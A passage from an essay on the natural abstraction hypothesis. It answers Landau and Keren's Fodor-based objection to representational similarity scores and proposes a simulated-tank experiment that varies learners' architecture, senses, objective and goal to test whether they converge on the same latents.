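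Their main argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the horse caused a mistake. It could also mean "dog or badly lit horse", and then there was no mistake. It might even stand for the pattern of light that reaches the eye. The causes of the state don't settle which reading is right. If two models both have a state like this, their agreement doesn't settle it either.

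One response is that the meaning of a state depends on what the system uses it for. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows this function to come from learning as well as evolution, so the account can apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren therefore want evidence about which parts of a network carry the content, how later parts use it, and how it contributes to success and failure. They think that without this evidence, similarity scores support only the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

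Landau and Keren are right about similarity scores, but the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which summaries help to predict distant parts of a system, and it doesn't depend on the philosophical claim about a single reality. In a simulated world, an experimenter can create cases where the possible meanings of a learner's state imply different predictions, such as horses in poor light, and see which meaning the learner's predictions match. Landau and Keren also compare Fodor's problem to the chance similarities that Gröger and colleagues found. This seems mistaken, because chance similarity shrinks as the sample grows, but more examples of badly lit horses wouldn't reveal what the state means.

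### A design that separates the causes

In a simulated world, the experimenter can control everything the learners share. The world could be a closed tank with 20 solid objects, each made of 200 particles joined by springs and jostled by heat. The objects would also carry an invented quantity that passes between them on contact and changes how they bounce. People have no word for this quantity, so if learners found it, neither human data nor a search for familiar concepts could explain why.

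Before training anything, the experimenter would divide each object into well-separated patches, calculate mediation and redundancy errors from the simulation, and use them to publish a list of predicted latents. The list would probably include each object's velocity, spin, temperature and amount of the invented quantity. The experimenter would pair each latent with a decoy, such as the vibration of a single marked particle, that varies as much and is as easy to read from the sensors but fails redundancy.

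The learners would push objects around the tank. They would differ in four respects, with three versions of each.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, recurrent network, convolutional network |
| Senses | Camera, microphones in the walls, pressure sensors in the floor |
| Objective, in addition to reward | Predicting the next observation, filling in hidden parts of the current one, none |
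| Goal | Gathering heavy objects, keeping one side cool, preventing collisions |

This gives 81 combinations, and five random starts for each would make 405 networks. Every network would train on its own runs of the simulation, and the experimenter would examine only those that passed a preset test of general capability. The most important comparisons are the 648 pairs of combinations that differ in all four respects.

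The experimenter would then use linear probes to test for each latent and decoy, subtracting the score obtained from an untrained network with the same architecture and senses. Changing the encoded value should also alter the learner's behaviour as a real change in the tank would. To check whether the list of predicted latents is incomplete, the experimenter would delete everything else from a network's activity. If performance collapsed, the network must rely on variables missing from the list, even if no one can name them.

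The experiment needs two shuffled controls. The first is the usual shuffle, which here pairs one learner's activity with the other's at unrelated moments. For the second, the experimenter trains new learners in a tank where each particle follows its path from a different run. Every particle moves as realistically as before, but the particles in an object no longer share a speed or temperature. Any agreement that remains between learners in this tank can't come from the predicted latents.

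Suppose learners that differ only in their random starts share 80% of the predicted latents. If learners that differ in all four respects still share 75%, while decoys and the shuffled tank give far lower figures, the structure of the tank is the best explanation. If the share falls to 20%, the experimenter can see which difference caused the drop. For example, a drop whenever the architecture changes would suggest that the agreement came from shared design, and a drop whenever the goal changes would be direct evidence against Wentworth's version of convergence.
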